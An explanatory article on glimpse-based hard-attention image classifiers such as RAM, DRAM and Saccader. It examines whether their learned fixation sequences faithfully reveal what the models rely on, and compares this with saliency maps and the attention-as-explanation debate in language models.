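# Do learned glimpse sequences show what a vision model uses?

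## What glimpse models are and what it means to inspect them

A glimpse model is a neural network that takes in an image as a series of small regions, called glimpses, instead of all at once. Most glimpse models are image classifiers, which give each photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "airplane". An ordinary classifier processes every pixel before it answers, while a glimpse model processes one region, uses the result to pick the next, and answers from the information it has accumulated. The location of each glimpse is a fixation, and the ordered list of fixations for one image is the glimpse sequence, which researchers call a scanpath when they compare it with human eye movements.

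Models that process a scene piece by piece are older than modern deep learning, but the usual starting point is the Recurrent Attention Model (RAM) from *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014). Mnih, Heess and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind for practical reasons. The computation needed to run a convolutional network, then the standard type for images, grows with the number of pixels, whereas a glimpse model's computation depends on the size and number of its glimpses. A glimpse model also does not process clutter outside its glimpses.

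### One image, step by step

The recurrent attention model (RAM) can classify a handwritten digit placed somewhere in a black image of 60 by 60 pixels. It starts at some location and cuts out three square patches centred there, 12, 24 and 48 pixels wide. It shrinks all three to 12 by 12, so the innermost patch stays sharp and the outer two become a blurred surround. The resulting 432 values are the glimpse, compared with 3,600 in the full image. A small network combines the glimpse with the coordinates of its location into a list of 256 numbers, and a second network merges that list into an internal memory kept between steps. A third network uses the memory to compute the centre of a bell curve, from which the model draws the next location at random. The process repeats for a fixed number of glimpses, after which an output network uses the memory to compute a probability for each of the ten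 digits.

RAM misclassified 2.29 percent of these images with four glimpses and 1.84 percent with eight. A two-layer convolutional network that processed the whole image misclassified 2.31 percent.

The fixation policy is the learned rule that turns the memory into a next fixation, or into a probability for each possible one. Mnih and colleagues write that their model "never senses the environment in full". This is true of sharp detail, but the blurred 48-pixel patch covers 64 percent of the image's area when the fixation is at the centre. A dot marking the fixation doesn't show how much of the image the patch covers.

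RAM learns only from the correct class of each training image, which is called label-only training. No label marks where the digit is. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and a training rule called policy gradient makes sampled fixations more likely when the reward that follows exceeds a baseline. This matters when someone reads the fixations as an explanation, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the fixations fell on the object or on something that tends to appear with it.

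Later models change RAM's individual parts more than its overall structure. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, list five parts that RAM already had and its successors kept: a module that turns a location into a glimpse, a network that extracts features from it, a memory, a fixation policy, and a module that turns the memory into an answer. They compare 24 models, including their own. Sixteen learn the fixation policy, and the other eight choose locations by a rule, such as looking where the current prediction is least certain.

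### Two paths through the model

Glimpse models belong to the family of attention mechanisms, which make some parts of an input count more than others. In *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2021) write nearly all of these mechanisms as f(g(x), x), where x is the image or features computed from it, g works out where attention should go, and f processes x accordingly.

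Under soft attention, g gives every region a weight and f receives all the regions. A region with a low weight can still contribute more than one with a high weight. For example, a region with weight 0.05 and a feature of size 40 adds 2 to the total, while a region with weight 0.9 and a feature of size 1 adds only 0.9. In *Saccader*, Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019) make the same objection to using soft attention as an explanation, and it recurs in a long dispute over attention weights in language models. Hard attention selects some regions and withholds the rest from the part of the model that answers. A withheld pixel has no weight, so it would seem that the selected regions must account for the answer.

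But x appears twice in the formula. The part that selects also draws on the image, and it may draw on much more of it than it passes along. A glimpse model therefore has two routes from image to output:

- Selection path: image → whatever the fixation policy receives (earlier glimpses, a blurred overview, or features of the whole image) → next fixation.
- Classification path: image → the region at that fixation → features → memory → answer.

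The selection path produces the glimpse sequence, and the classification path takes it as an input. The sequence shows where the selected content came from, but not why the model selected it or what the model did with it.

In Saccader, a system built by Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, the patches the classifier reads can leave out parts of the image that influenced which patches were chosen. The classifier works on patches of 77 by 77 pixels from photographs of 224 by 224. A separate attention network, with a wider view, chooses among 361 possible locations for those patches. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the wider view does not harm interpretability, because the classification path is still limited to 77 by 77 pixels. They are right about which pixels the classifier reads. But grass at the edge of the photograph could steer the attention network to a patch that contains a dog and no grass,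 and the grass would still have influenced the result.

In other designs, the paths that choose fixations and produce the answer share components. RAM uses one memory for both. EVA (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) has two recurrent layers, which carry memory from one step to the next. The lower layer sets the next fixation and the upper one gives the label. The upper layer receives the lower one's state, so information used to choose a location can also affect the label. Both models also include each fixation's coordinates in the glimpse features, so the location is itself part of the evidence, separate from the pixels there.

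### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if it looks right to people. People easily confuse the two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for testing them separately and for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. In an example from *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a plausible heat map for a pneumonia detector highlights the areas of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease.

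Suppose a classifier is trained on thousands of photographs of dogs on lawns. It labels a new photograph "dog", and the explanation given is a box around the dog's head. Replacing only the lawn with snow changes the label, but removing only the dog does not. The box is a plausible explanation, because a person would look at the head, but it is not a faithful one, because the classifier relied on the grass.

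The dog example is invented, but backgrounds do influence real classifiers. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds and compared image classifiers' accuracy on them with their accuracy on the same objects over plain grey. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points for airplanes on buildings and by 24 for cats on grass. For dogs, it shifted by about two points at most on any of the eight backgrounds, including grass. How much the background matters depends on the object, and a person cannot guess it from the picture.

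Training a model to give better-looking explanations does not reliably close the gap between what the explanations show and what the model uses. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted shortcuts in a set of small images, including backgrounds that tended to go with a particular class, and trained networks to concentrate their heat maps on the object. The share of the heat map on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points. Adding training images that showed only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

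That result is partly encouraging for glimpse models. Hard attention removes pixels from the classification path, much as the object-only images removed the background, so it can change what a model relies on and not just how its explanation looks. But Dembinsky and colleagues had masks that marked the object. A fixation policy trained only on labels may well keep background such as grass, because it has no mask to exclude it.

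### The trouble with heat maps made afterwards

Much of the interest in glimpse models comes from dissatisfaction with the main alternative, the saliency map. This is a heat map, computed after an ordinary model has answered, that shades each pixel by its estimated influence on the answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the maps. If a map describes what the network has learned, it should change a great deal. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score would shift with a small change in each pixel, did change, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a coarser method based on the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, and they closely resembled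 the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained model.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass this test and still be uninformative. A failure can also be slightly misleading. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites later work in which similarity scores stayed high because some structure of the input image survives the randomisation. Still, new methods continue to produce maps that barely change. For SplitLRP, a new method, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports similarity scores of about 0.99 and 1.00 between maps made before and after randomising the last three feed-forward layers of an image network.

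The more pressing difficulty in 2026 is that there is no settled way to tell which maps to trust. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers, the newer type now dominant in computer vision. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven methods on a breast MRI classifier by deleting the regions each map ranked highest and tracking the model's confidence. If a map is faithful, confidence should collapse early, which gives a low score. When they blacked out the regions, the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random order scored 0.355, so the maps looked no better than chance. When they used the same maps but blocked the regions inside the network instead, random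 order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

Saliency maps can still be useful. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that had learned to label a picture "automobile" whenever a white square appeared in the corner. On pictures with the square, the gradient map pointed to the corner 96 percent of the time and Grad-CAM did so 100 percent of the time. But the experimenters had planted the square and knew where to check. Saliency maps are harder to check on mammograms. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, found that the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or very near the cancer in 58 percent of images of non-dense breasts but only 44 percent of dense ones. Part of that gap came from differences in lesion type. But the classifiers also relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, so some maps that missed the cancer may have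 correctly shown what the classifier used.

A glimpse sequence is appealing because it is a step in the model's computation, whereas a saliency map is a reconstruction. Elsayed and colleagues speak of "interpretability by design", and Pan and colleagues call scanpaths "an auditable record" of the evidence a model selected. Such a record would be especially useful in medicine, where a convincing but wrong heat map could mislead a clinician. But Jacovi and Goldberg write that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and that models presented as inherently interpretable should face the same tests as everything else.

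### Four questions for any glimpse model

1. Which pixels can reach the answer? The architecture often settles this. Hassler and colleagues distinguish models that sample the image itself from models that first run the whole image through a network and then sample the resulting features. In the latter, a feature at one location already summarises a neighbourhood, so the region that counts is larger than the location suggests. A direct check is to hold the fixations fixed, alter pixels outside every glimpse, and confirm that the output stays exactly the same.

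2. What has the part that chooses already taken in? In RAM it has only the earlier glimpses, blurred surrounds included. AdaptiveNN, the system that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, built, starts with a quick glance at the whole image. Wang and colleagues call its fixation patterns "a critical window" into how it decides. The more the selecting part has received before the first fixation on the list, the more of the decision may already lie behind it.

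3. Does the answer change when the fixations change? One can run the model on fixations from outside, either random ones or those of another model, which is called policy transfer. If the answers stay the same, the model's own choice of locations explains little about them. An occlusion test blanks out the chosen regions and measures how much accuracy falls. It needs a comparison with blanks of the same size elsewhere, since any blank makes an image abnormal. Baselines matter here because small regions can be surprisingly informative: in the 2014 experiments, a single 8-by-8 glimpse at a random spot in a 28-by-28 image was enough to name the digit 57 percent of the time.

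4. Can a person predict the model from its glimpse sequence? Researchers call this forward simulation: people receive the input and the explanation, without access to the model, and say what the model will answer. The scoring needs care. If a model is right on 75 percent of images, a person who ignores the glimpses and simply names the object will predict it correctly about 75 percent of the time. The images that tell something are the ones the model gets wrong, where a person has to foresee the particular mistake.

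## House numbers read with only class labels

In 2014, researchers used two closely related models to argue that a network can learn where objects are from labels that only name them. The first, RAM, recognized handwritten digits. Six months later, Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu (2014) presented the Deep Recurrent Attention Model (DRAM), which transcribes house numbers in photographs, in *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention*. They wrote that it "learns to both localize and recognize multiple objects" from class labels alone. If they were right, a fixation would mark the object the label refers to. Whether training on labels can produce such fixations depends on what the training rule rewards.

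### Digits among clutter

In RAM's hardest test, each image contained a digit and fragments of other digits. Mnih and colleagues scattered four fragments, each 8 by 8 pixels, over images of 60 by 60 pixels, and eight fragments over images of 100 by 100. For the larger images, they gave RAM a fourth patch, 96 pixels wide. When the fixation is at the centre, that patch covers 92 percent of the image, but each of its 144 values represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

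| Model | Error, 60 × 60 | Error, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 8.09% | 14.35% |
| RAM, 4 glimpses | 4.96% | 9.41% |
| RAM, 6 glimpses | 4.08% | 8.31% |
| RAM, 8 glimpses | 4.04% | 8.11% |
| RAM, 8 random glimpses | 14.4% | 28.4% |

These figures are from the published paper. In their preprint, Mnih and colleagues reported a smaller lead on the 60-by-60 images, with 5.23 percent for eight glimpses against 7.83 percent for the convolutional network.

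A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, suggested the comparison with a random policy in the table's last row. Mnih and colleagues trained the same kind of model on eight locations drawn uniformly at random, and its error was more than three times as high. Where the glimpses fall therefore matters a great deal on average. The comparison is less informative about any single image, because the random-glimpse model is a separate network trained on random glimpses, not the original network given random locations.

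Another reviewer objected that the convolutional baselines were too weak. Mnih and colleagues replied that they had matched the models' numbers of parameters, which is a reasonable way to compare designs but doesn't show how well a convolutional network can do. Later results supported the reviewer. In *Dynamic Capacity Networks* (2015), Almahairi, Ballas and colleagues ran a deeper convolutional network over the whole of each 100-by-100 image and got an error of 1.70 percent, compared with RAM's 8.11. Their own system, which runs a low-capacity network everywhere and a high-capacity one on eight selected patches, got 1.39 percent. Clutter is evidently not much of an obstacle for a decent network that processes every pixel. RAM's results are better evidence that its fixation policy works than that glimpses are the best way to handle clutter.

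RAM did at least save computation. In their reply to the reviewers, Mnih and colleagues reported that going from the smaller images to the larger ones multiplied the convolutional network's running time by 2.33 and a four-glimpse RAM's by 1.11.

### How one reward moves a fixation

RAM's classifier has a known target, the correct label. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore adjust it, together with the memory and the network that processes each glimpse. The fixation policy has no such target. *Attentional Network for Visual Object Detection* (2017) makes the same point about a later glimpse model: no dataset lists the proper glimpse locations, but it is fairly easy to tell whether a location turned out to be useful. So the policy learns by trial and error, using the policy-gradient rule called REINFORCE. For each location the model samples, the rule changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

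change in θ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(l | history)

Here α is the learning rate, R is the reward at the end of the sequence, and b is the baseline, a running prediction of that reward. The last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes the sampled location l more probable, given the glimpses so far. θ moves in that direction when R is greater than b and in the opposite direction when R is less than b.

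RAM's bell curve, or Gaussian, keeps the arithmetic simple. If the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (l − μ)/σ². Suppose the mean of the horizontal coordinate is 0.20, on a scale where 0 is the centre of the image and 1 the right edge. The standard deviation is 0.1, the model happens to sample 0.30, the baseline is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.01. The derivative is 0.10/0.01 = 10, and the new mean depends on the answer:

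- Right answer: 0.20 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) × 10 = 0.24
- Wrong answer: 0.20 + 0.01 × (0 − 0.6) × 10 = 0.14

In an image 60 pixels wide, the mean moves 1.2 pixels toward the sampled location after a right answer and 1.8 pixels away from it after a wrong one. The wrong answer has the larger effect because the baseline had predicted a reward of 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0. (The example treats the mean as a free number. In RAM, the update changes the weights of the network that outputs the mean, so it also shifts the means for other images.)

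Nothing in the calculation refers to the digit, and R is the same for every glimpse in the sequence. Suppose RAM chooses five locations, four on empty background and one on the digit, and then names the digit correctly. The rule makes all five choices more likely, including the four that contributed nothing.

Over many images the undeserved rewards tend to cancel. If a glimpse has no effect on the answer and the model is right 60 percent of the time, the mean in the example moves by +0.04 in 60 percent of cases and by −0.06 in the other 40 percent, which averages to zero. But nothing moves the useless glimpse to a better location either, so it stays wherever its starting weights, chance and the updates for other glimpses have left it. A trained model's glimpse sequence can therefore contain fixations that look just like the useful ones but that training had no signal to correct.

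Some evidence suggests that this looseness matters in practice. *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization* (2021) compared glimpse policies in two simulated environments, a grid world and a simple physics simulation. The policy trained on the task reward spread its glimpses much more widely than one trained to gather information about the scene, even though both had the same setting for encouraging randomness. The paper's conjectured explanation is that the task reward does not give a clear and consistent signal about where to look.

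The baseline keeps the noise manageable. In *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models*, Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) used DRAM's training method to train a four-glimpse model on digits of varying size and position. Its error was 1.81 percent with this kind of correction and 3.11 percent without it. They also report that the rule reinforces or discourages only locations the model has tried, so a part of the image it never visits produces no signal, and no baseline can fix this. When they left out the extra terms that encourage exploration, the model came to use the same glimpse scale for every image. A region without fixations may therefore be uninformative, or the policy may never have tried it.

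The number of glimpses is also a product of training. RAM normally takes the same number for every image. Lu (2019), in *Revisit Recurrent Attention Model from an Active Sampling Perspective*, modified RAM to decide for each image when to stop, without losing accuracy. The modified version also handled sequences longer than those it was trained on much better than the original did. The original's last glimpse therefore does not show when the model had enough evidence.

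### The parts of DRAM

DRAM keeps RAM's cycle of glimpse, memory and next location, but uses larger networks and divides the memory in two. It has five parts:

- The glimpse network turns a patch and its coordinates into a list of features. One branch processes the pixels and another the location, and the network multiplies their outputs element by element. For house numbers the pixel branch has three convolutional layers.
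- The recurrent network has two layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, which can hold information over many steps. The lower layer receives the glimpse features. The upper layer receives the lower layer's output.
- The emission network uses the state of the upper layer to compute the next location.
- The context network takes a shrunken, low-resolution copy of the whole image and sets the starting state of the upper layer, so that the first fixation need not be random.
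- The classification network uses the state of the lower layer to compute a probability for each label.

Ba and colleagues separated the two layers because they worried that the low-resolution copy would offer a "short cut". If the classifier could use the copy directly, learning to classify from it would be much easier than learning to combine several glimpses, and the fixations might become irrelevant to the answer. So the context network feeds only the upper layer, while the lower layer starts from zeros. Information flows from the lower layer to the upper one but never directly back. (EVA reverses the layers' roles.) Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues kept the same separation in their own model for the same reason.

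DRAM's glimpse sequence is more informative than that of a model whose classifier receives an overview of the image, because the pixels of DRAM's context copy cannot enter the classification path directly. The copy can change the answer only by changing where the glimpses fall. That is still a real influence, and the glimpse coordinates are part of the evidence, as in RAM. Each glimpse does, however, include a coarser patch around the sharp one.

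### From the probability of a label to a reward

Mnih and colleagues had presented RAM as an agent earning rewards. Ba and colleagues derived almost the same training rule by starting from the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Their derivation shows what the fixations are for.

Let I be the image, y its correct label, W the model's weights, and l a complete glimpse sequence. DRAM samples its locations, so many sequences are possible for one image. The probability of the correct label is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one:

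p(y | I, W) = Σ p(l | I, W) p(y | l, I, W)

Training should raise the logarithm of this quantity. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of glimpses, however, so nobody can compute the sum. Ba and colleagues use a standard inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound, F, that is easier to work with:

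log p(y | I, W) ≥ Σ p(l | I, W) log p(y | l, I, W) = F

Suppose a model has two sequences and produces each half the time. With one, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and with the other, 0.1. The overall probability is 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. The bound is the average of log 0.9 and log 0.1, or −1.20. If the policy learns to always take the better sequence, both the log probability and the bound rise to −0.11. Raising the bound therefore pushes the model toward sequences that help its own classifier predict the correct label.

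To shorten the formulas, let q be the probability that the model produces a given sequence, and c the probability that its classifier then gives the correct label. Differentiating F with respect to the weights, which ∇ denotes here, gives two terms for each sequence:

∇F = Σ q × (∇ log c + log c × ∇ log q)

The first term improves the classifier on the glimpses it received. The second changes the probability of that glimpse sequence by an amount that depends on how well the classifier did. Summing over all possible sequences is infeasible, so Ba and colleagues sample a few and average the results.

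In this raw form the second term is very noisy. A logarithm has no lower limit, so a fixation that misses the object can produce an enormous update. Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues give an example in which one glimpse sequence leads to a probability of 0.01 for the correct class and another to 0.02. Both have probably missed the relevant part of the image and may be equally bad in practice. But the logarithms of these probabilities differ by 0.69, as much as the logarithms of 0.5 and 1. Early in training, differences between bad glimpses therefore have a large effect on the bound.

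DRAM's remedy is to replace the logarithm with RAM's reward R, minus a baseline b computed from the upper layer. With M sampled sequences, the update becomes:

∇F ≈ (1/M) Σ (∇ log c + λ (R − b) × ∇ log q)

The constant λ balances the two terms. The second term is the REINFORCE rule from the worked example, applied to a whole sequence. After the substitution, the update no longer follows the bound exactly, and Ba and colleagues call it approximate optimisation.

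The object's position does not appear in the derivation. The model will learn to find the object if that helps the classifier and no easier strategy works equally well.

For images with several objects, DRAM outputs one label after another, with a fixed number of glimpses for each and a special label to mark the end of the sequence. The reward at each label is the number of labels correct so far. Ba and colleagues discard the training signal from everything after the first mistake, a restriction they call crucial. This reduces undeserved credit because later glimpses no longer count, but the three glimpses for each digit still share that digit's reward.

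### Pairs, sums and house numbers

Ba and colleagues began with two tests on handwritten digits. In the first, each 100-by-100 image contained two digits and distracting noise, and the model had four glimpses to identify the pair from 55 possible combinations. RAM misclassified 9 percent of the images, DRAM without its context network 7 percent, and the full DRAM 5 percent. The context network uses an overview of the image, but the overview's pixels never reach the classifier directly. The improvement from 7 to 5 percent must therefore come through the choice of glimpse locations, including any information their coordinates convey.

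In the second test, the model had to give the sum of two digits on an empty background. The sum is a weaker label, since 5 and 5 give the same total as 3 and 7. DRAM's error was 2.5 percent and a convolutional network's was 3.2 percent.

Ba and colleagues were surprised by how much the glimpses differed between the two tasks. The addition model switched back and forth between the two digits, whereas the pairs model followed a different pattern. The switching might be a way to check the digits or to refresh the model's memory of one digit before adding the other, but the paper tests neither idea. The tasks also differed in more than their labels, because the pairs appeared among noise and the digits to be added did not. One could remove the third and fourth glimpses from the addition model and measure how many sums it still gets right. If the number barely changed, the policy's return glimpses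 would contribute little to the answer.

The main experiment used the Street View House Numbers dataset, which has about 200,000 photographs of house numbers with one to five digits. An answer counts as correct only if every digit and the number of digits are right. DRAM takes three glimpses per digit and three more for the end-of-sequence label, so the longest numbers take 18 glimpses.

| Model | Error on whole numbers |
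|---|---|
| Best earlier convolutional network | 3.96% |
| Ba and colleagues' own convolutional network | 4.11% |
| One DRAM, single run | 5.1% |
| One DRAM, averaged over sampled runs | 4.4% |
| Forward and backward DRAMs, averaged | 3.9% |

*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes the best earlier network. DRAM's error rate is only slightly lower, at 3.9 percent against 3.96, a difference of roughly eight house numbers in about 13,000 test images. Its advantage in computation is much larger. The combined DRAM needs about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations per image, while the convolutional network that Ba and colleagues built needs 2.1 billion.

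The 3.9 percent error comes from combining several glimpse sequences, and for anyone who wants to inspect the model, that matters more than the margin. A single DRAM often added digits where the number should have ended, so Ba and colleagues trained a second model to transcribe the digits from right to left and wrote a rule for merging the two answers. They also averaged each model's predictions over several sampled glimpse sequences. Those samples are probably similar, since with the paper's settings each location scatters by only about two pixels around its mean. But the forward and backward models take their glimpses in opposite directions, so the answer that beats the convolutional network depends on at least two quite different glimpse sequences and a merging rule. With one sequence per answer, the error is 5.1 percent, higher than that of both convolutional networks.

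### Did DRAM learn where the digits are?

Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues say the appeal of such models is that one can learn "what signals the algorithm is using by seeing where it is looking". For house numbers, the visible evidence is two videos of DRAM running on test images, one for each direction. In them, the fixations move along the number and follow its slope when the digits climb or descend. A model that swept across every image at a fixed height would not follow the slope, so the policy does respond to the picture. But these are sample runs, and the paper doesn't report how often the fixations land on the right digit.

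The dataset includes a box around every digit, about 600,000 in all, so one could measure how often the three glimpses for a given digit fall inside its box and compare the result with that of a simple left-to-right sweep through the middle of the image. Ba and colleagues report no such measurement.

Their best quantitative evidence is indirect. They made a second set of images, 110 pixels square instead of 54, by keeping more of the wall around each number while leaving the digits the same size. They ran the DRAM trained on small images on these larger ones, drew a 54-by-54 box around its glimpse locations, and ran the model again on the contents of the box. The error was 5.7 percent, close to the 5.1 percent on the original crops. A convolutional network trained on small images was wrong half the time when given shrunken versions of the large ones. One retrained on the large images for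 a week had an error of 5.60 percent.

This is a better test than a video because the transcription depends on the fixations. A box that cut off a digit would almost always cause a wrong transcription, so with an error of 5.7 percent, the boxes must have contained the whole number in roughly 94 percent of images or more.

But the model may not have needed to search much. Ba and colleagues made the larger images by enlarging the box around each number, and if they enlarged it evenly on all sides, the number stayed near the middle. A fixed 54 by 54 pixel box at the centre of every image, without glimpses, might then have worked about as well. They do not report that comparison, nor the error on the larger images before the second run, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the fixations. At most, the experiment shows that the glimpses surround the number as a whole, not that the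 three glimpses before a "7" fell on the 7.

A related problem is that the original crops depended on the digits' positions, even though DRAM never received those positions as training targets. Ba and colleagues prepared the photographs in the same way as Goodfellow and colleagues, who found the smallest rectangle containing all the digit boxes, enlarged it by 30 percent in each direction, resized that crop to 64 by 64 pixels and then took a random 54-by-54 piece. The house number should therefore span about 49 of the 54 pixels, both across and down. Because the cropping had already located the number, DRAM only had to move from one digit to the next within a picture that contained little else.

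Cropping images using digit boxes was normal practice at the time. Goodfellow and colleagues also worked with a much larger internal collection that had no boxes, so they estimated the centre of each number automatically. Almahairi and colleagues were unusual in trying the original, uncropped photographs. They note that earlier work, DRAM included, used digit boxes "as extra information", and that most training images show well-centred digits while test images contain more clutter. Their system made errors on 16.6 percent of the uncropped images, and on 11.6 percent when it applied its compute-intensive network to every patch. The system differs in design from DRAM, and they warn against comparing the figures directly. Even so, its error rates are several times higher, which suggests that cropping had removed much of the task.

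The labels also carried some information about position. Ba and colleagues listed each number's digits from left to right. For a house numbered 472, the model gets its first reward by outputting 4, and the easiest way to do that reliably is to take the first glimpses at the left. The backward model, the same kind of network trained with the labels in reverse order, learned to start at the right, so the reading direction came from the labels rather than the images. *A Multiclass Multiple Instance Learning Method with Exact Likelihood* (2018) lists both complete digit sequences and digit locations among the extra annotations that most work on this dataset uses.

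"Only class labels" accurately describes DRAM's training targets but understates the information it had. The number nearly filled each picture, and the labels gave its digits in order. With this help, DRAM learned to move its glimpses along the digits, which is still an achievement for a model trained with a reward of a few points per image.

Learning positions from labels also doesn't require sampled fixations. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) describes a module that crops and rescales an image smoothly enough for ordinary backpropagation, rather than policy gradient, to adjust the crop. On the same house-number crops, a network with this module had an error of 3.6 percent in a single run, and on looser crops it had 3.9 percent against 4.5 for DRAM. In a network trained on photographs of 200 bird species with only species labels, one copy of the module learned to select heads and another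 the middle of the body, though this finding also rests on looking at examples.

### Dog breeds

Photographs of house numbers are unusually orderly. Researchers later tried DRAM on everyday photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but a group at Google took an early step in that direction within weeks. In *Attention for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Sermanet, Frome and Real (2014) applied a model with almost the same structure to 120 breeds of dog. They started from full photographs, without the boxes around the dogs that most earlier work on the dataset had relied on in both training and testing. This removes the cropping problem. They also replaced DRAM's small glimpse network with GoogLeNet, a powerful convolutional network they had first trained on a thousand ImageNet classes.

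Each glimpse combined up to three square patches around the same point. Their sides were a quarter, a half and the whole of the image's shorter dimension, and the model resized each patch to 96 by 96 pixels. Sermanet and colleagues measured accuracy for different combinations of patches and for one, two and three glimpses.

| Patches in each glimpse | 1 glimpse | 2 glimpses | 3 glimpses |
|---|---|---|---|
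| Small, sharp patch only | 43.5% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| Medium patch only | 70.1% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Large, coarse patch only | 70.3% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Small and medium | 70.7% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| All three | 76.3% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

The best version, with all three patches, slightly outperformed a GoogLeNet that scored 75.5 percent using the whole photograph. The second and third glimpses together added only half a percentage point to its accuracy.

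The likely reason is the size of the large patch. When centred on the image, it covers the full central square of the photograph, so one glimpse can contain the whole dog and much of its surroundings. Extra glimpses helped more when the model received only the small patch, which covers a sixteenth of that square. They added about six points, though the gain levelled off after the second glimpse. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network may not have carried enough information from the early glimpses through to the classifier. If so, a person inspecting a three-glimpse sequence would give weight to early fixations whose content the network had largely lost before it classified the image.

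The glimpse positions look sensible. The model with one sharp glimpse most often chose a spot on or near the dog's face, although it had never received the position of a face or a dog. Sermanet and colleagues show ten randomly selected images for each of four versions of the model, which is better evidence than hand-picked examples, but again they give no count. They also mention that the background in this dataset has little to do with the breed, so a policy that sent its glimpses to the lawn would earn few rewards. The background might be more informative in photographs of boats, which usually include water.

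However, the version that placed a single sharp glimpse well, on the dog's face, was right only 43.5 percent of the time, while the version with a single large, coarse patch was right 70.3 percent of the time. In the full model, both patches share one centre, so a plot of the fixation shows one dot on the face. The coarse patch, which also contains the rest of the dog, is more accurate on its own, but someone looking at the dot would naturally conclude that the model had identified the breed from the face.

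In photographs with two dogs, the model often placed its glimpse halfway between them. Sermanet and colleagues think this happens because the network outputs a single pair of coordinates, and the average of two good targets can be a bad one. A Gaussian policy has the same limitation because it has one peak, so it cannot favour two separate places without also favouring the space between them. The model may therefore place a glimpse on the grass between two dogs for reasons unrelated to the grass.

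## Attention weights in language models: the dispute over explanation

The evidence that DRAM's glimpses fall on the right digits consists largely of examples that look right. For years, researchers in language processing relied on similar examples when they treated attention weights as explanations. If a model labelled a film review negative and a heat map of its weights was darkest over "waste", that seemed to explain the answer. In 2019, "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" tested this reading. Later arguments about attention in images mostly repeat the arguments in these two papers.

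### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied what was then a standard design. An encoder turns each word t of a text into a list of numbers, h_t. An attention module gives each word a weight α_t, with all the weights adding up to 1, and a final layer with parameters θ computes the answer from the weighted sum:

answer = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t)

Here σ turns the result into a probability. The main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, so the numbers for each word also depend on the words around it. Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-way classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explain the answers, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different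 weights should produce different answers.

The first test compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each word. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table also includes a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Where an entry has two numbers, there is one for each class.

| Task | τ, LSTM encoder | τ, word-by-word encoder |
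|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital discharge notes | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | −0.02 | 0.68 |

A τ of 0.34 means that the two rankings put about 67 percent of word pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50. The gap between the columns is informative because a weight on "waste" applies to that word alone in the word-by-word model, but in the LSTM it applies to a list of numbers that also contains information from the rest of the sentence. A heat map over the words therefore looks more precise than it is for the LSTM. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth about importance, but gradients and a second measure, the change in the answer after deleting a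 word, agreed with each other better than attention weights agreed with either.

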